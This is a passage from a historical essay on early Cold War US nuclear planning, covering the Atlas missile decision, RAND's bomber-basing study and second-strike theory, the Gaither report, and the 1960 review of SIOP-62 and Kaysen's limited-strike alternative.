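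By 1960 another Air Force committee had concluded that the arrangement had worked "extremely well". Its chairman, Clark Millikan, and three other members had served on the Teapot Committee, so they were partly judging their own advice. But the committee also found that the company's missile laboratory had grown far beyond the original plan and could come to restrict competition among technical ideas.

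### The Killian panel and national priority

The Secretary of the Air Force approved the new programme on 19 March 1954, and in May the Air Force gave Atlas its highest priority. Schriever set up his headquarters in a former school near Los Angeles, where his officers wore civilian clothes to avoid attention. But Atlas still had to compete with the other services' programmes for money and materials, and only the president could give it priority over them.

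In 1954 Eisenhower had asked James Killian, the president of MIT, to lead a panel of scientists on the danger of surprise attack. In February 1955 the panel recommended that the government give the intercontinental missile the highest national priority and also develop a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles, which could be ready sooner. In July von Neumann joined Gardner and Schriever in briefing Eisenhower and the National Security Council. Atlas received top national priority in September. Soon afterwards the Pentagon cut the number of authorities that had to review the programme from 42 to ten.

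The Teapot Committee's advice was unusually influential. Atlas first flew in June 1957. It entered service in 1959, between five and six years after the committee reported and slightly sooner than the committee had estimated. As built, the missile weighed about 250,000 pounds and had three engines.

Von Neumann's fear of a Soviet lead was partly justified. The Soviet Union made the first successful flight of an intercontinental missile in August 1957, but it was slow to deploy them. In September 1961, American intelligence analysts estimated that it had only four operational.

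### "Why not today?"

Writers on nuclear strategy often quote von Neumann on attacking the Soviet Union: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He is supposed to have added that if someone suggested five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock.

The quotation seems to have first appeared in print in Clay Blair's *Passing of a Great Mind* (1957), an obituary published in Life magazine on 25 February that year. Blair dated the remark to 1950 but did not say where von Neumann made it or who heard it. Some later accounts confuse the two dates. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a review of William Poundstone's book about von Neumann, says Life published the quotation in 1950. The difference matters because von Neumann could have denied or explained a remark printed in 1950, but he was dead by the time Blair's article appeared.

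This is thin evidence for the exact words, but the opinion is believable. Preventive war had respectable supporters at the time, including John Williams, a mathematician at RAND, and Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, who said in August 1950 that Americans should become the first "aggressors for peace". Some Air Force officers held similar views. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes a general who advised, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit."

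Von Neumann's own words are grim, but they do not propose starting a war. In 1951 he wrote to Lewis Strauss that the conflict with the Soviet Union would "very probably lead to an armed 'total' collision", and concluded that the United States must arm as fast as possible. He had little reason to be discreet with Strauss, who shared his distrust of the Soviet government. At a Senate hearing in 1955 on his nomination to the Atomic Energy Commission, von Neumann described himself as violently anti-Communist and more militaristic than most people. That June, in an essay for Fortune called *Can We Survive Technology?*, he asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence.

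Von Neumann probably argued for preventive war in conversation around 1950, when the Soviet Union had few bombs. By 1953 he was putting his effort into a missile that would take years to build. Truman and Eisenhower both considered preventive war and rejected it, and in the autumn of 1954 Eisenhower approved a policy paper that ruled it out.

### How far game theory shaped the plans

Von Neumann had helped found game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that he worked out the case for attack mathematically. In Field's view, von Neumann saw the Cold War as a prisoner's dilemma. The table ranks the outcomes of such a game from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking listed first.

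| | Soviet Union waits | Soviet Union attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **United States waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by attacking whether the Soviet Union waits (4 rather than 3) or attacks (2 rather than 1). The same is true for the Soviet Union, so two players who care only about their own results will both attack, although both would do better if neither attacked. Field concludes that deterrence worked because people are less purely self-interested than the theory assumes.

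Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replies that there is no evidence von Neumann held this view. Poundstone, one of the writers Field relies on, doubted that anyone around 1950 saw the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. He thought von Neumann would more plausibly have seen it as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

Zagare also shows that the game gives no reason to hurry. The players normally choose without knowing each other's choice, so neither goes first. If the United States did go first and attacked, the Soviet Union would see the attack and respond in kind, leaving each with a payoff of 2. A preference for attacking at one o'clock rather than five must therefore come from something outside the game, such as a belief that surprise would destroy the enemy's bombers on the ground.

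That belief is about bombers and airfields, and whether the table is right also depends on it. If enough Soviet bombers would survive to destroy American cities, the United States does better to wait than to attack as long as the other side waits too, and two entirely selfish players can leave each other alone. So Field does not need unselfish leaders to explain why deterrence held once both sides could retaliate. Unselfishness is a more convincing explanation for the early 1950s, when the United States might have attacked while suffering much less damage in return.

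Whatever von Neumann believed, game theory seems to have had little direct effect on war plans. Field himself cites the historian David Rosenberg, who found that the strategists' conceptual work "generally had little relevance" to the officers who drew up the plans between 1945 and 1960. Paul Erickson's history, *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015), describes mathematicians at RAND using the theory on narrow tactical problems, such as a duel between a fighter and a bomber, where they could put numbers on success and failure. That was much harder to do for a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory with unusual imagination, wrote in 1960 that its promise in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled".

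Von Neumann based his most influential advice, the case for the Atlas missile, on the weight of a bomb, the reach of its blast and how widely missiles would scatter around an aim point. None of these depends on what an opponent decides to do, so the advice did not need game theory.

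## The RAND study of bomber bases and the idea of a force that survives attack

RAND's first large systems analysis, a comparison of whole military systems by cost and effectiveness, went badly. In the late 1940s the Air Force wanted to know what kind of bomber should carry atomic bombs to the Soviet Union. A team under the mathematician Edwin Paxson compared a huge number of combinations of aircraft, bombs and tactics, looking for the cheapest way to do a given amount of damage. In 1950 it recommended a large fleet of cheap turboprop bombers, many of them as decoys. The Air Force was committed to fast jets and rejected the advice.

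An invented example shows how a search for the lowest cost can go wrong. Suppose forty bombers must reach their targets. A slow bomber costs $1 million and has a 40 per cent chance of getting through, while a fast one costs $3 million and has an 80 per cent chance. The Air Force would need 100 slow bombers, for $100 million, or 50 fast ones, for $150 million. The slow fleet is cheaper, but it loses 60 crews instead of 10. No commander would accept the slow fleet, which comes out ahead only because the analyst has given the crews no value. Paxson's team also needed figures that nobody had, such as how strong Soviet defences would be years later.

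### A question about air bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND for advice on choosing overseas bases, and RAND gave the job to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician. The request mainly concerned the cost of building and running bases. Wohlstetter asked instead how the choice of bases would affect the whole bomber force in a Soviet attack. He and three colleagues, Fred Hoffman, R. J. Lutz and Henry Rowen, completed their main report, R-266, in April 1954.

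Most of the bombers were B-47s, jets that could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and back. The Air Force expected to have about 1,600 in 1956, but its American bases were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets. It had therefore planned to send nearly all its combat-ready B-47s overseas when war began, to operate from places such as Britain and French Morocco.

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266; Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared four ways of basing bombers. They could operate from advanced overseas bases near the Soviet Union or from intermediate overseas bases farther away. They could also be based in the United States and refuel either from tanker aircraft or at overseas airfields.

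The comparison depended on the distances from the base to the target, to the best points for entering Soviet air defences, to the base's source of supplies, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it.

Distance to the target mattered because tankers were expensive. A B-47 force refuelled in the air cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at 1,750, and ten times as much at 5,200, because each additional tanker added less range than the last. An overseas refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of American-based B-47s. Such bases also helped bombers get through Soviet defences. Aircraft flying straight from the United States would all arrive from the north, where the Soviet Union could concentrate its day fighters, but aircraft that refuelled farther south could approach from several directions and make more use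 of darkness.

Supply was one drawback of permanent overseas bases, because keeping a bomber wing abroad in peacetime raised its cost by more than half. Their closeness to Soviet airfields was an even greater drawback.

### The attack the analysts assumed

The analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 400 bombs of 100 kilotons in 1956, but thought the true figure might be half or twice that. They estimated that it had about 1,000 medium bombers, mainly Tu-4s, which were copies of the American B-29, and 100 heavy bombers. A Tu-4 could not attack the United States and return without refuelling, so the analysts allowed for one-way missions. They also thought the Soviet Union would probably strike first and would have as much incentive to do so as Japan had in 1941.

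On these assumptions, a surprise attack with 120 bombs on SAC's American bases could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. With adequate warning the loss would fall below 20 per cent, because most of the aircraft could take off in time. On a base with one wing, about 65 per cent of the aircraft could leave within an hour of the order. But eighteen of the American bases were so close to the edge of the radar network that they would have less than two hours' warning, and some less than one.

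Many overseas bases would have no more than 45 minutes' warning of a high-altitude attack and 15 minutes or less of a low one. If the crews took off every time a Soviet aircraft appeared, they would never prepare their own attack. B-47s might wait on these bases for three days before their first mission. One 40-kiloton bomb with a CEP of 4,000 feet (the distance from the target within which half of such bombs would land) would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the exposed aircraft on most bases.

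Another RAND paper allows a rough check of that figure. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) calculated that a 500-kiloton bomb would disable an unsheltered bomber within 17,400 feet. By the cube-root rule, a 40-kiloton bomb would do so within about 7,500 feet. A bomb with a CEP of 4,000 feet would land within that distance nine times in ten.

### What each system would cost

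The analysts gave each system the same set of Soviet industrial targets to destroy. They then added up three years' spending on bombers, tankers, bases and defences, including replacements for bombers destroyed on the ground. The overseas systems in the table already have better defences than the Air Force had planned.

| Where the B-47s operate | 30 Soviet bombs used against SAC | 120 bombs | 240 bombs |
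|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | $32.5 billion; 580 lost on the ground | $47.1 billion; 1,500 lost | $64.4 billion; 3,020 lost |
| Intermediate overseas bases | $36.1 billion; 140 lost | $54.3 billion; 980 lost | No figure |
| United States, refuelling in the air | $40.1 billion; 22 lost | $45.9 billion; 256 lost | $63.7 billion; 977 lost |
| United States, refuelling on the ground overseas | $22.4 billion; 40 lost | $26.4 billion; 395 lost | $34.3 billion; 913 lost |

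Ground refuelling is cheapest in every column. It costs less than the advanced bases mainly because far fewer bombers are destroyed on the ground. It has no such advantage over air refuelling, which also keeps its bombers in the United States, but it is still cheaper because tankers cost so much. The intermediate bases do poorly because they need many tankers and are still within reach of Soviet bombers.

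The last column is somewhat unfair to the advanced bases, because the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would hit them twice for every American strike. But they also left out damage to runways, fuel and workshops, which would have hurt those bases most. The ranking is the same with 120 bombs.

The gap widened when each system was given the same $40 billion budget. The ground-refuelled force could destroy 501 targets, the advanced overseas force 165 and the air-refuelled force 88. A larger attack saturates the defences, so putting more of the budget into usable bombers produces a more than proportional increase in targets destroyed.

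Under the preferred system, the bombers would be based inside the American radar network and spend only two or three hours at an overseas airfield near enemy territory, on an irregular schedule. The Soviet Union could bomb the airfields themselves, but runways are hard to destroy. To knock out 35 of 60 refuelling bases with 80 per cent confidence, it would need about 300 bombs, each able to wreck a runway within 1,000 feet of the burst, which is roughly the effect of a five-megaton surface burst.

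R-266 was a much better study than Paxson's. It set a minimum chance of survival for crews and varied the attack instead of relying on a single forecast. However, it did not try to choose the best targets, and most of its calculations used Soviet industry as the target. It could therefore show which bases would let SAC destroy Soviet industry most cheaply, but not whether destroying industry was the right aim.

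### Did the Air Force follow the advice?

According to R-266, the Air Force was already reducing its reliance on overseas bases, although the study is known for bringing the bombers home. Heavy bombers used overseas bases mainly for short stops, and since early 1954 the Air Force had been planning to operate some B-47 wings the same way. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the planned system "currently is moving even closer to the preferred system" and attributed the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile.

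The study may still have prompted some of the changes that the report describes, because RAND had briefed the Air Force on the results before publication. In *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a later review of RAND's work, Vick and Ashby argue that at critical moments RAND saw threats to air bases before its sponsors did. They were RAND analysts judging RAND, but the claim is reasonable in this case because the old plan for 1956 included little protection against atomic attack.

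SAC adopted only part of the recommendation. It kept more of its force in the United States and trained crews to take off faster, and by 1960 about a third of its bombers were ready to leave within fifteen minutes. But it also bought several hundred KC-135 jet tankers and came to rely on air refuelling, which R-266 had found so expensive. R-266 had assumed slower tankers and a force made up mostly of B-47s. As longer-range B-52s replaced the B-47s, SAC had less reason to refuel on the ground, but bombers based overseas were still exposed to attack.

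### From bomber bases to the second strike

Wohlstetter's team knew that its solution would not last. Evacuation depends on warning, and a ballistic missile would give almost none. Wohlstetter and Hoffman estimated that better radar might give two and a half to three minutes' notice, which "would barely permit even prayer". They also estimated that by 1960 about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy over 80 per cent of SAC's bombers.

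The RAND analysts proposed underground shelters, which would exploit the missile's poor accuracy. A 500-kiloton warhead with a CEP of three nautical miles has about an even chance of disabling an unsheltered bomber at its aim point. A shelter able to withstand 55 pounds per square inch would reduce the warhead's destructive radius from 17,400 to about 3,600 feet, which by the CEP formula lowers that chance to about 3 per cent. Accurate bombers carrying very large bombs could still defeat the shelters, so SAC would also need other protection.

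The same paper contains the strategic argument that made Wohlstetter famous. SAC was meant to prevent a Soviet attack. If it could survive one, the Soviet Union would know that the United States could devastate it "whether we strike first or second". Otherwise, SAC's vulnerability would encourage an attack.

Wohlstetter made the argument public in January 1959 in his article "The Delicate Balance of Terror". He argued that deterrence depended on having a second-strike force, which was hard to achieve, whereas many people assumed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. Such a force has to be affordable to maintain in peacetime, and it has to survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets.

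The success rates at each stage multiply. If 20 per cent of a hypothetical force of 1,000 bombers survive the attack, 80 per cent of those receive the order, 70 per cent of those reach the Soviet border and half of those get past the defences, only 56 reach their targets. The number of bombers a country has before a war is therefore a poor guide to how many could retaliate.

The distinction also changed how to judge a new weapon. General Dale Smith of the Air Force argued that unprotected missiles at overseas bases helped deterrence, because the Soviet Union could not hit them and the United States together without giving one or the other time to respond. Wohlstetter (1960), in *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, worked through Smith's own example. A missile on a low path from Vladivostok would take 24 minutes to reach San Francisco, and radar in Alaska would detect it after 11. A second missile,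 timed to hit Okinawa at the same moment, would leave Vladivostok three minutes after that detection. In those three minutes the Americans would have to interpret the signal, decide to retaliate, launch from Okinawa and hit the Soviet site, but the flight alone would take longer.

He also thought it wrong to fire missiles on radar evidence, since that would let "a piece of electronic equipment" start a world war. A bomber could take off on a doubtful warning and turn back, but a launched missile could not be recalled. Retaliation therefore had to depend on forces that could survive an attack, which was the strongest practical conclusion of his work.

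Herman Kahn, also at RAND, was more concerned with what would happen if deterrence failed. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he argued that the United States should prepare to survive and recover, partly by building shelters. Wohlstetter also thought that even a good deterrent could fail, and he rejected the view that a small retaliatory force was enough. Kahn drew more public anger because he compared hypothetical wars by how many millions of people they would kill, but he was right that a government also needs a plan in case deterrence fails.

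### The Gaither report and the missile gap

In 1957 Eisenhower's science advisers organised a study of civil defence under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired RAND's board. The panel widened its subject to include the survival of SAC, and Wohlstetter briefed it. In November, a month after Sputnik, the panel warned that SAC might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles by 1959. It asked for about $44 billion over five years, including $25 billion for fallout shelters. Eisenhower thought the panel exaggerated the danger and rejected most of the new spending, although he supported measures to get bombers into the air sooner.

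The report was secret, but newspapers soon published its gloomy conclusions. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might have 100 intercontinental missiles around 1960 and 500 a few years later. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused the administration of allowing a "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped persuade analysts that the United States was ahead.

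Wohlstetter's argument did not depend on a Soviet lead in missiles, because even a smaller force can destroy bombers parked in the open. But he and Hoffman had calculated that a coordinated attack would take about 150 missiles, far more than the Soviet Union had ready in 1961. He was right that the danger could develop, but he expected it too soon.

The assumptions in R-266 varied in accuracy too. Later estimates also put the Soviet stockpile in 1956 at about 400 weapons. The Soviet Union had built roughly 850 Tu-4s and already had a jet medium bomber, the Tu-16, which the analysts had left out of their forecast for that year. These aircraft could have attacked bases in Europe, so the report's case against operating there holds up well.

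The study's case about bases in the United States depended on more doubtful assumptions. The Soviet Union had far fewer than 100 heavy bombers in 1956, so most of the attackers would have been medium bombers on one-way flights. The analysts assumed, based on SAC's own experience, that nearly all the bombers could cross the American radar line within 30 to 60 minutes of one another. It was prudent to design bases to withstand such a well-coordinated attack, but SAC's experience did not show that Soviet crews could carry one out.

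### SAC's reply

Robert Sprague, who took over the Gaither study when its chairman fell ill, later recalled raising the danger of a surprise attack with General LeMay, SAC's commander. By Sprague's account, LeMay said that American reconnaissance aircraft would show him Soviet bombers assembling, and that he would destroy them before they took off. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay replied that it was his policy.

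If SAC could count on attacking first, advanced bases were an advantage, because bombers there could reach Soviet airfields sooner. Wohlstetter's team had considered this possibility and found that SAC would destroy most of the main industrial targets before it eliminated the Soviet bomber force, which could scatter and use emergency airfields just as SAC could. American knowledge of those airfields was also poor, and some of it came from German photographs taken during the Second World War.

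The U-2 spy plane weakened this last objection after 1956, and a Soviet force with few long-range bombers was easier to attack than the analysts had assumed. LeMay's plan was therefore less reckless militarily than it sounds, but it was politically dangerous because it depended on correct warning and a quick decision to start a nuclear war. A general who expected to lose his bombers if he waited had a strong reason to treat doubtful evidence as proof.

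### Brodie's doubts and Wohlstetter's defence

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at RAND, had written in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to prevent wars. He accepted that bombers needed protection, but he came to think that the economists and mathematicians around him knew too little history and politics. In 1978 he wrote that he had never accepted that the balance of terror was delicate. Even if a Soviet leader calculated that an attack would probably destroy most of SAC, he would still be risking his country if he was wrong.

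The figures in R-266 lend some support to this objection. If a surprise attack destroyed 75 to 85 per cent of 1,600 B-47s, between 240 and 400 would remain. Wohlstetter would have pointed out that these might lack tankers, orders or usable bases, but the Soviet leaders could not have known how many would get through.

Whether the Russians would attack anyway was a strategic question, and Wohlstetter and Hoffman had answered it with little hesitation. They concluded that the Russians, unless desperate or bungling, would attack "if and only if" they were highly confident of eliminating most of SAC. The "only if" is plausible, but the "if" implies that an opportunity is a sufficient reason for war, and Wohlstetter and Hoffman offered no evidence about Soviet intentions to support it.

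In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, a lecture to Air Force officers, Wohlstetter (1958) defended the method by arguing that military staffs had to make assumptions too. He used the B-36 bomber as an example. Its planners first wanted it in 1941 in case Britain fell, then in case the island campaign against Japan failed, and later in case the United States could not obtain overseas bases. They had to trade range against speed with no agreed way to weigh one against the other. An analyst faced the same problem but had to state the assumptions, so others could criticise them. He warned that systems analysis was "not a substitute for sense", and that asking the right questions and inventing better alternatives mattered more than manipulating a model.

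This is a good answer to people who preferred unaided military judgement. Anyone who doubted the number of Soviet bombs assumed in R-266 could read across the table and see whether the ranking changed. It is a weaker answer to Brodie. The analysts varied the size of the attack from 30 bombs to 240, but they had no comparable way to vary how willing Soviet leaders were to launch it. This limitation was acceptable for choosing between air bases, since a government has to protect its bombers even if an attack is unlikely. The limitation mattered more when the Gaither panel used the same fear to argue for tens of billions of dollars in new spending, because the right amount to spend depends on the likelihood of attack.

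## The White House review of the first integrated war plan, and McNamara's changes

By 1960 SAC was no longer the only American command with a large nuclear force, and commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific had their own bombs and war plans. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), a briefing for President Kennedy, these commanders planned to strike about half of the targets. Two of them might target the same airfield, and one command's aircraft might fly into another's explosions. The Navy was also about to deploy Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. In August 1960 the government ordered one plan for all these forces, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first version, SIOP-62, was named for fiscal year 1962.

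### How the planners built SIOP-62

Eisenhower had already asked what such a plan should attack. In November 1958 a small, secret staff under the National Security Council briefed him on a hypothetical war in which American forces killed 196 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies within a month. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), he thought it would be wrong to go further and "require a 100 per cent pulverization of the Soviet Union". He asked for a study of whether to aim at military forces, at cities and industry, or at a mixture.

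Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey, who ran the staff, recommended the mixture in October 1959. In his study, he put the assurance of delivery, the chance that at least one weapon would reach the bomb release point, between 75 and 90 per cent. He also used a 90 per cent probability of doing the required damage. This second figure presumably applied only to weapons that arrived, because a target with a 75 per cent chance of receiving a weapon cannot have a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed. *Damage expectancy* combines the two figures into the calculated probability of destroying a target to a stated level, after allowing for failures and losses on the way. With a 75 per cent assurance of delivery, it would be 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68 per cent.

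In February 1960 Eisenhower approved the mixed target system and a minimum assurance of 75 per cent. That summer he agreed that General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, should draw up the target list and the plan with a joint staff at SAC's headquarters in Omaha. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wrote in a *Memorandum for the Record* that he feared SAC would gain control of a budget that "nobody could reexamine". By November the Air Force had 146 of the 200 people on the joint staff, according to *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP* by the naval planner Paul Blackburn (1960).

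The staff cut a catalogue of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations. Many of these stood close together, so 1,060 aim points covered them all. The planners ranked the targets by points. SAC already had one scale for military sites and another for cities and industry, but the scales had no common unit, so someone had to judge whether an airfield scoring ten mattered as much as a steel mill scoring ten. The planners invented a third scale to merge the two. Burke, in his *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, called it an arbitrary judgement with "no real mathematical validity".

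The planners then assigned weapons to each aim point until the calculated assurance reached the level they wanted. The alert force, which could leave on 15 minutes' warning, had 1,685 weapons. With 14 hours to prepare, the full force could launch 3,267, slightly more than three for each aim point. The plan's fourteen options differed in how much time the forces had to prepare, not in their objectives. The plan allowed attacks on some countries to be withheld, but the Joint Chiefs designed it "for execution as a whole".

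### The visit to Omaha

Eisenhower worried that the services would add up everybody's ideal requirements and bankrupt the country, while Burke worried that SAC would use the plan to argue for more bombers at the expense of Polaris. George Rathjens, who worked for the president's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, thought the Navy had instigated the review. In the American Archive's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (1986), he recalled that Burke arranged it through Kistiakowsky and the president's naval aide, Pete Aurand. Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had served on the Teapot Committee, claimed to be reluctant to take the job, but Rathjens suspected that he secretly relished it.

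Rathjens went to Omaha first to look around, then returned with Kistiakowsky and Herbert Scoville of the CIA for briefings from 3 to 5 November 1960. The visitors were not entirely neutral. One service had helped to arrange the inspection of another, and Rathjens preferred the Navy's view that a force able to destroy the Soviet Union as a society was enough. But Kistiakowsky's main criticisms were about method, and others could check them.

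The planners had stressed how objective their procedure was and how much they used computers. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* reported that the procedure had so many consecutive steps involving judgement that the points system and the machine calculations "appear to be of very secondary importance". The staff had worked out two very important parts of the plan by machine and then redone them by judgement, in effect discarding the calculations. Kistiakowsky also thought some of the computing might be unsound.

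He nevertheless recommended putting the plan into effect, as the best that anyone could expect under the circumstances. The staff had followed its instructions, and with so many weapons available, the plan would do enormous damage even if it assigned them inefficiently. He was more concerned about later plans for a smaller force, such as one that had survived a surprise attack. A poor method would then understate what that force could do and produce "evidence" (the quotation marks are his) that the country needed more weapons. He asked for a review of the instructions and procedures before the next plan.

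### From a percentage to a number of weapons

Suppose each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of reaching and destroying its target, and the weapons fail independently. The chance that all n weapons aimed at one target fail is 0.4ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4ⁿ.

| Weapons per target | Chance of destroying the target | Weapons for 1,000 targets | Targets destroyed on average |
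|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1,000 | 600 |
| 2 | 84% | 2,000 | 840 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 3,000 | 936 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 4,000 | 974 |

Meeting a requirement of 75 per cent therefore takes two weapons per target, 90 per cent takes three and 97 per cent takes four. The second thousand weapons destroy 240 more targets, but the fourth thousand destroy only 38 more. Burke had this in mind when he wrote that very high assurance lay on "the flat part of the curve".

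In February 1960 Eisenhower's assistant Gordon Gray told him that the choice between 75 and 90 per cent made "a tremendous difference" to the number of weapons and the size of the forces, according to Gray's *Memorandum of Meeting with the President*. The existing forces and stockpile were adequate for 75 per cent but not for 90. Eisenhower approved the lower figure. Approving the higher one would have created a shortage of weapons without any change in the Soviet Union.

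The planners in Omaha treated the Pentagon's guidance on assurance of delivery as a minimum. Assurance in SIOP-62 averaged 85 per cent, and Blackburn complained that it went as high as 97 per cent for some 200 aim points. Rathjens remembered the guidance as about 90 per cent, though he may have been thinking of the damage figure from Hickey's study. He too recalled that the staff aimed higher than it had to.

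The result also depends on how well the planners expect their own weapons to work. If each has a 70 per cent chance of success, three are enough for a 97 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, but if each has a 50 per cent chance, it takes six. Missiles were so new that there was little data on their reliability, and Burke noted that the planners backed up each missile with a bomb from an aircraft, which he thought reasonable for the time being. But if the weapons work as expected, this kind of caution leads to what critics called *overkill*. For example, when four weapons with a 60 per cent chance each are sent against one target, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least two will succeed.

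There was a good argument for requiring a high chance of destruction against some targets. If eight missile sites threaten American cities and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance against each, the chance of destroying all eight is only 43 per cent. At 97 per cent, it rises to 78 per cent. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) quotes a Joint Chiefs' report that set the assurance at 95 per cent for targets "representing a direct threat" to the United States. Such a high figure makes sense if the missiles are still on their launchers. It makes less sense in retaliation, when many of them would already have been fired, and it makes hardly any sense for a steel mill. Rathjens thought that a Soviet leader deciding whether to attack would not care whether a given target had a 50 or a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed.

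The planners also counted only blast damage. The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific wanted them to include fire and radiation, which would have reduced the number of weapons for each target. Blackburn wrote that the plan's standards would require 300 to 500 kilotons to do the damage he thought 20 kilotons had done at Hiroshima, where much of the destruction came from fire.

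With time left over in Omaha, Rathjens asked for an atlas, picked the Soviet city that seemed most like Hiroshima and looked up what the plan assigned to it. He remembered that it assigned one weapon of about 4.5 megatons, some 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and three more of over a megaton each. By the cube-root rule, the largest weapon alone would devastate about 45 times the area destroyed at Hiroshima, so most of its effect would fall outside the city.

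In the Navy's example, reported in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004), the criteria of SIOP-62 called for three 80-kiloton weapons against a Soviet city like Nagasaki, where one 22-kiloton weapon had been enough in 1945. The total is about eleven times the yield used at Nagasaki, but less than a thirtieth of what Rathjens remembered. The two figures are for different cities, and Rathjens was speaking 26 years later, so neither confirms the other. The Navy's figure is the more cautious evidence of overkill.

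### Why Eisenhower did not act

Rathjens recalled that the report confirmed Eisenhower's worst fears and visibly upset him. Eisenhower reportedly said later that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Rathjens expected Eisenhower to replace Power within a week and was astonished when nothing happened. He put it down to Eisenhower's temperament and the little time he had left in office.

The advice gave Eisenhower little reason to intervene. Kistiakowsky had told him to put the plan into effect and improve the next one. The commanders agreed that the current plan was better than the separate plans it replaced. It also followed from a target system that Eisenhower had approved in February, so rejecting it would have meant reopening his own decision with less than two months left in office and no alternative ready.

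Gates and the Joint Chiefs approved SIOP-62 in Omaha on 2 December. Burke told his admirals that they had relied on Power's presentation and approved the plan "without study", because the target list was not yet available. The plan took effect in April 1961, when Kennedy was president.

### The search for alternatives

Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, ordered a review of the planning in March 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst then working at the Pentagon, drafted a memorandum that went to the senior commanders in May. It proposed ways of holding back a reserve, sparing cities and centres of government, and leaving some communist countries out of an attack. The commandant of the Marine Corps had objected that SIOP-62 treated communist countries alike, whether or not they were fighting the United States. The Joint Chiefs estimated in June that the full attack would kill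 about 104 million people in China and 2.6 million in Poland.

The most detailed alternative came from Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on McGeorge Bundy's White House staff. The Soviet Union was threatening Western access to West Berlin, and American plans included sending ground forces into East Germany. Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, asked whether the president would order SIOP-62 after Soviet troops had driven back three divisions. The alert force would kill 37 per cent of the Soviet population and the full force 54 per cent, counting only deaths in the first 72 hours.

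He also warned about false alarms. Bombers sent towards the Soviet Union could turn back after about six hours, but they would then need about eight hours on the ground before leaving again. Recalling them would leave the country weaker in the middle of a crisis, so officials might refuse to accept that an alarm was false.

Kaysen proposed planning a small first strike on Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The United States would launch it in response to a defeat on the ground in Europe, not evidence of an imminent Soviet nuclear attack, so it was not pre-emptive in the strict sense. He counted 46 home bases for bombers, 26 bases they might use on the way to the United States, and 16 aim points for missile sites. The home bases and missile sites, 62 aim points in all, had to be hit first. If 21 of them lay close enough to another for one bomber to attack both, 41 bombers would be enough. He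 assumed that a quarter of the aircraft sent would drop out on the way, so the raid needed about 55.

The bombers would fly low, cross the border at many points and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of one another. Because the bombs would explode in the air, there would be little fallout. Kaysen thought the first raid might kill fewer than a million people and perhaps not many more than 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its force and threaten to use it against Soviet cities if the Soviet Union attacked American ones.

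Kaysen admitted that much of this was guesswork. He called the allowance for losses "quite arbitrary", and it included nothing for Soviet air defences. There might be more missile sites than he had counted, and submarines might already be at sea. If the raid missed one in ten of the first 62 aim points, six bases would remain, some with bombers that could each carry several megaton weapons. The raid also left the shorter-range missiles aimed at Western Europe for later attacks. Kaysen had shown that a much smaller attack was worth studying, but Kennedy could not judge from his figures how likely it was to work.

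A week later the Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy on SIOP-62 and argued against carrying out only part of it. They said planners could not quickly rework it once a war began, and weapons held back might not survive. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, but many of these were near cities. The Soviet Union therefore might not recognise a limited attack even if Washington announced one, and fallout from it would still kill many millions.

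These were strong objections to leaving the cities out of SIOP-62, but they were weaker against Kaysen's proposal, which had fewer than a tenth as many aim points and used weapons that caused little fallout. The Joint Chiefs had a better reply to him in their June report, where they had estimated that even a pre-emptive attack under the existing plan would severely damage only 42 per cent of Soviet strategic attack forces. If that was right, a raid by 55 bombers was unlikely to disarm the Soviet Union.

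### SIOP-63 and the "no cities" options

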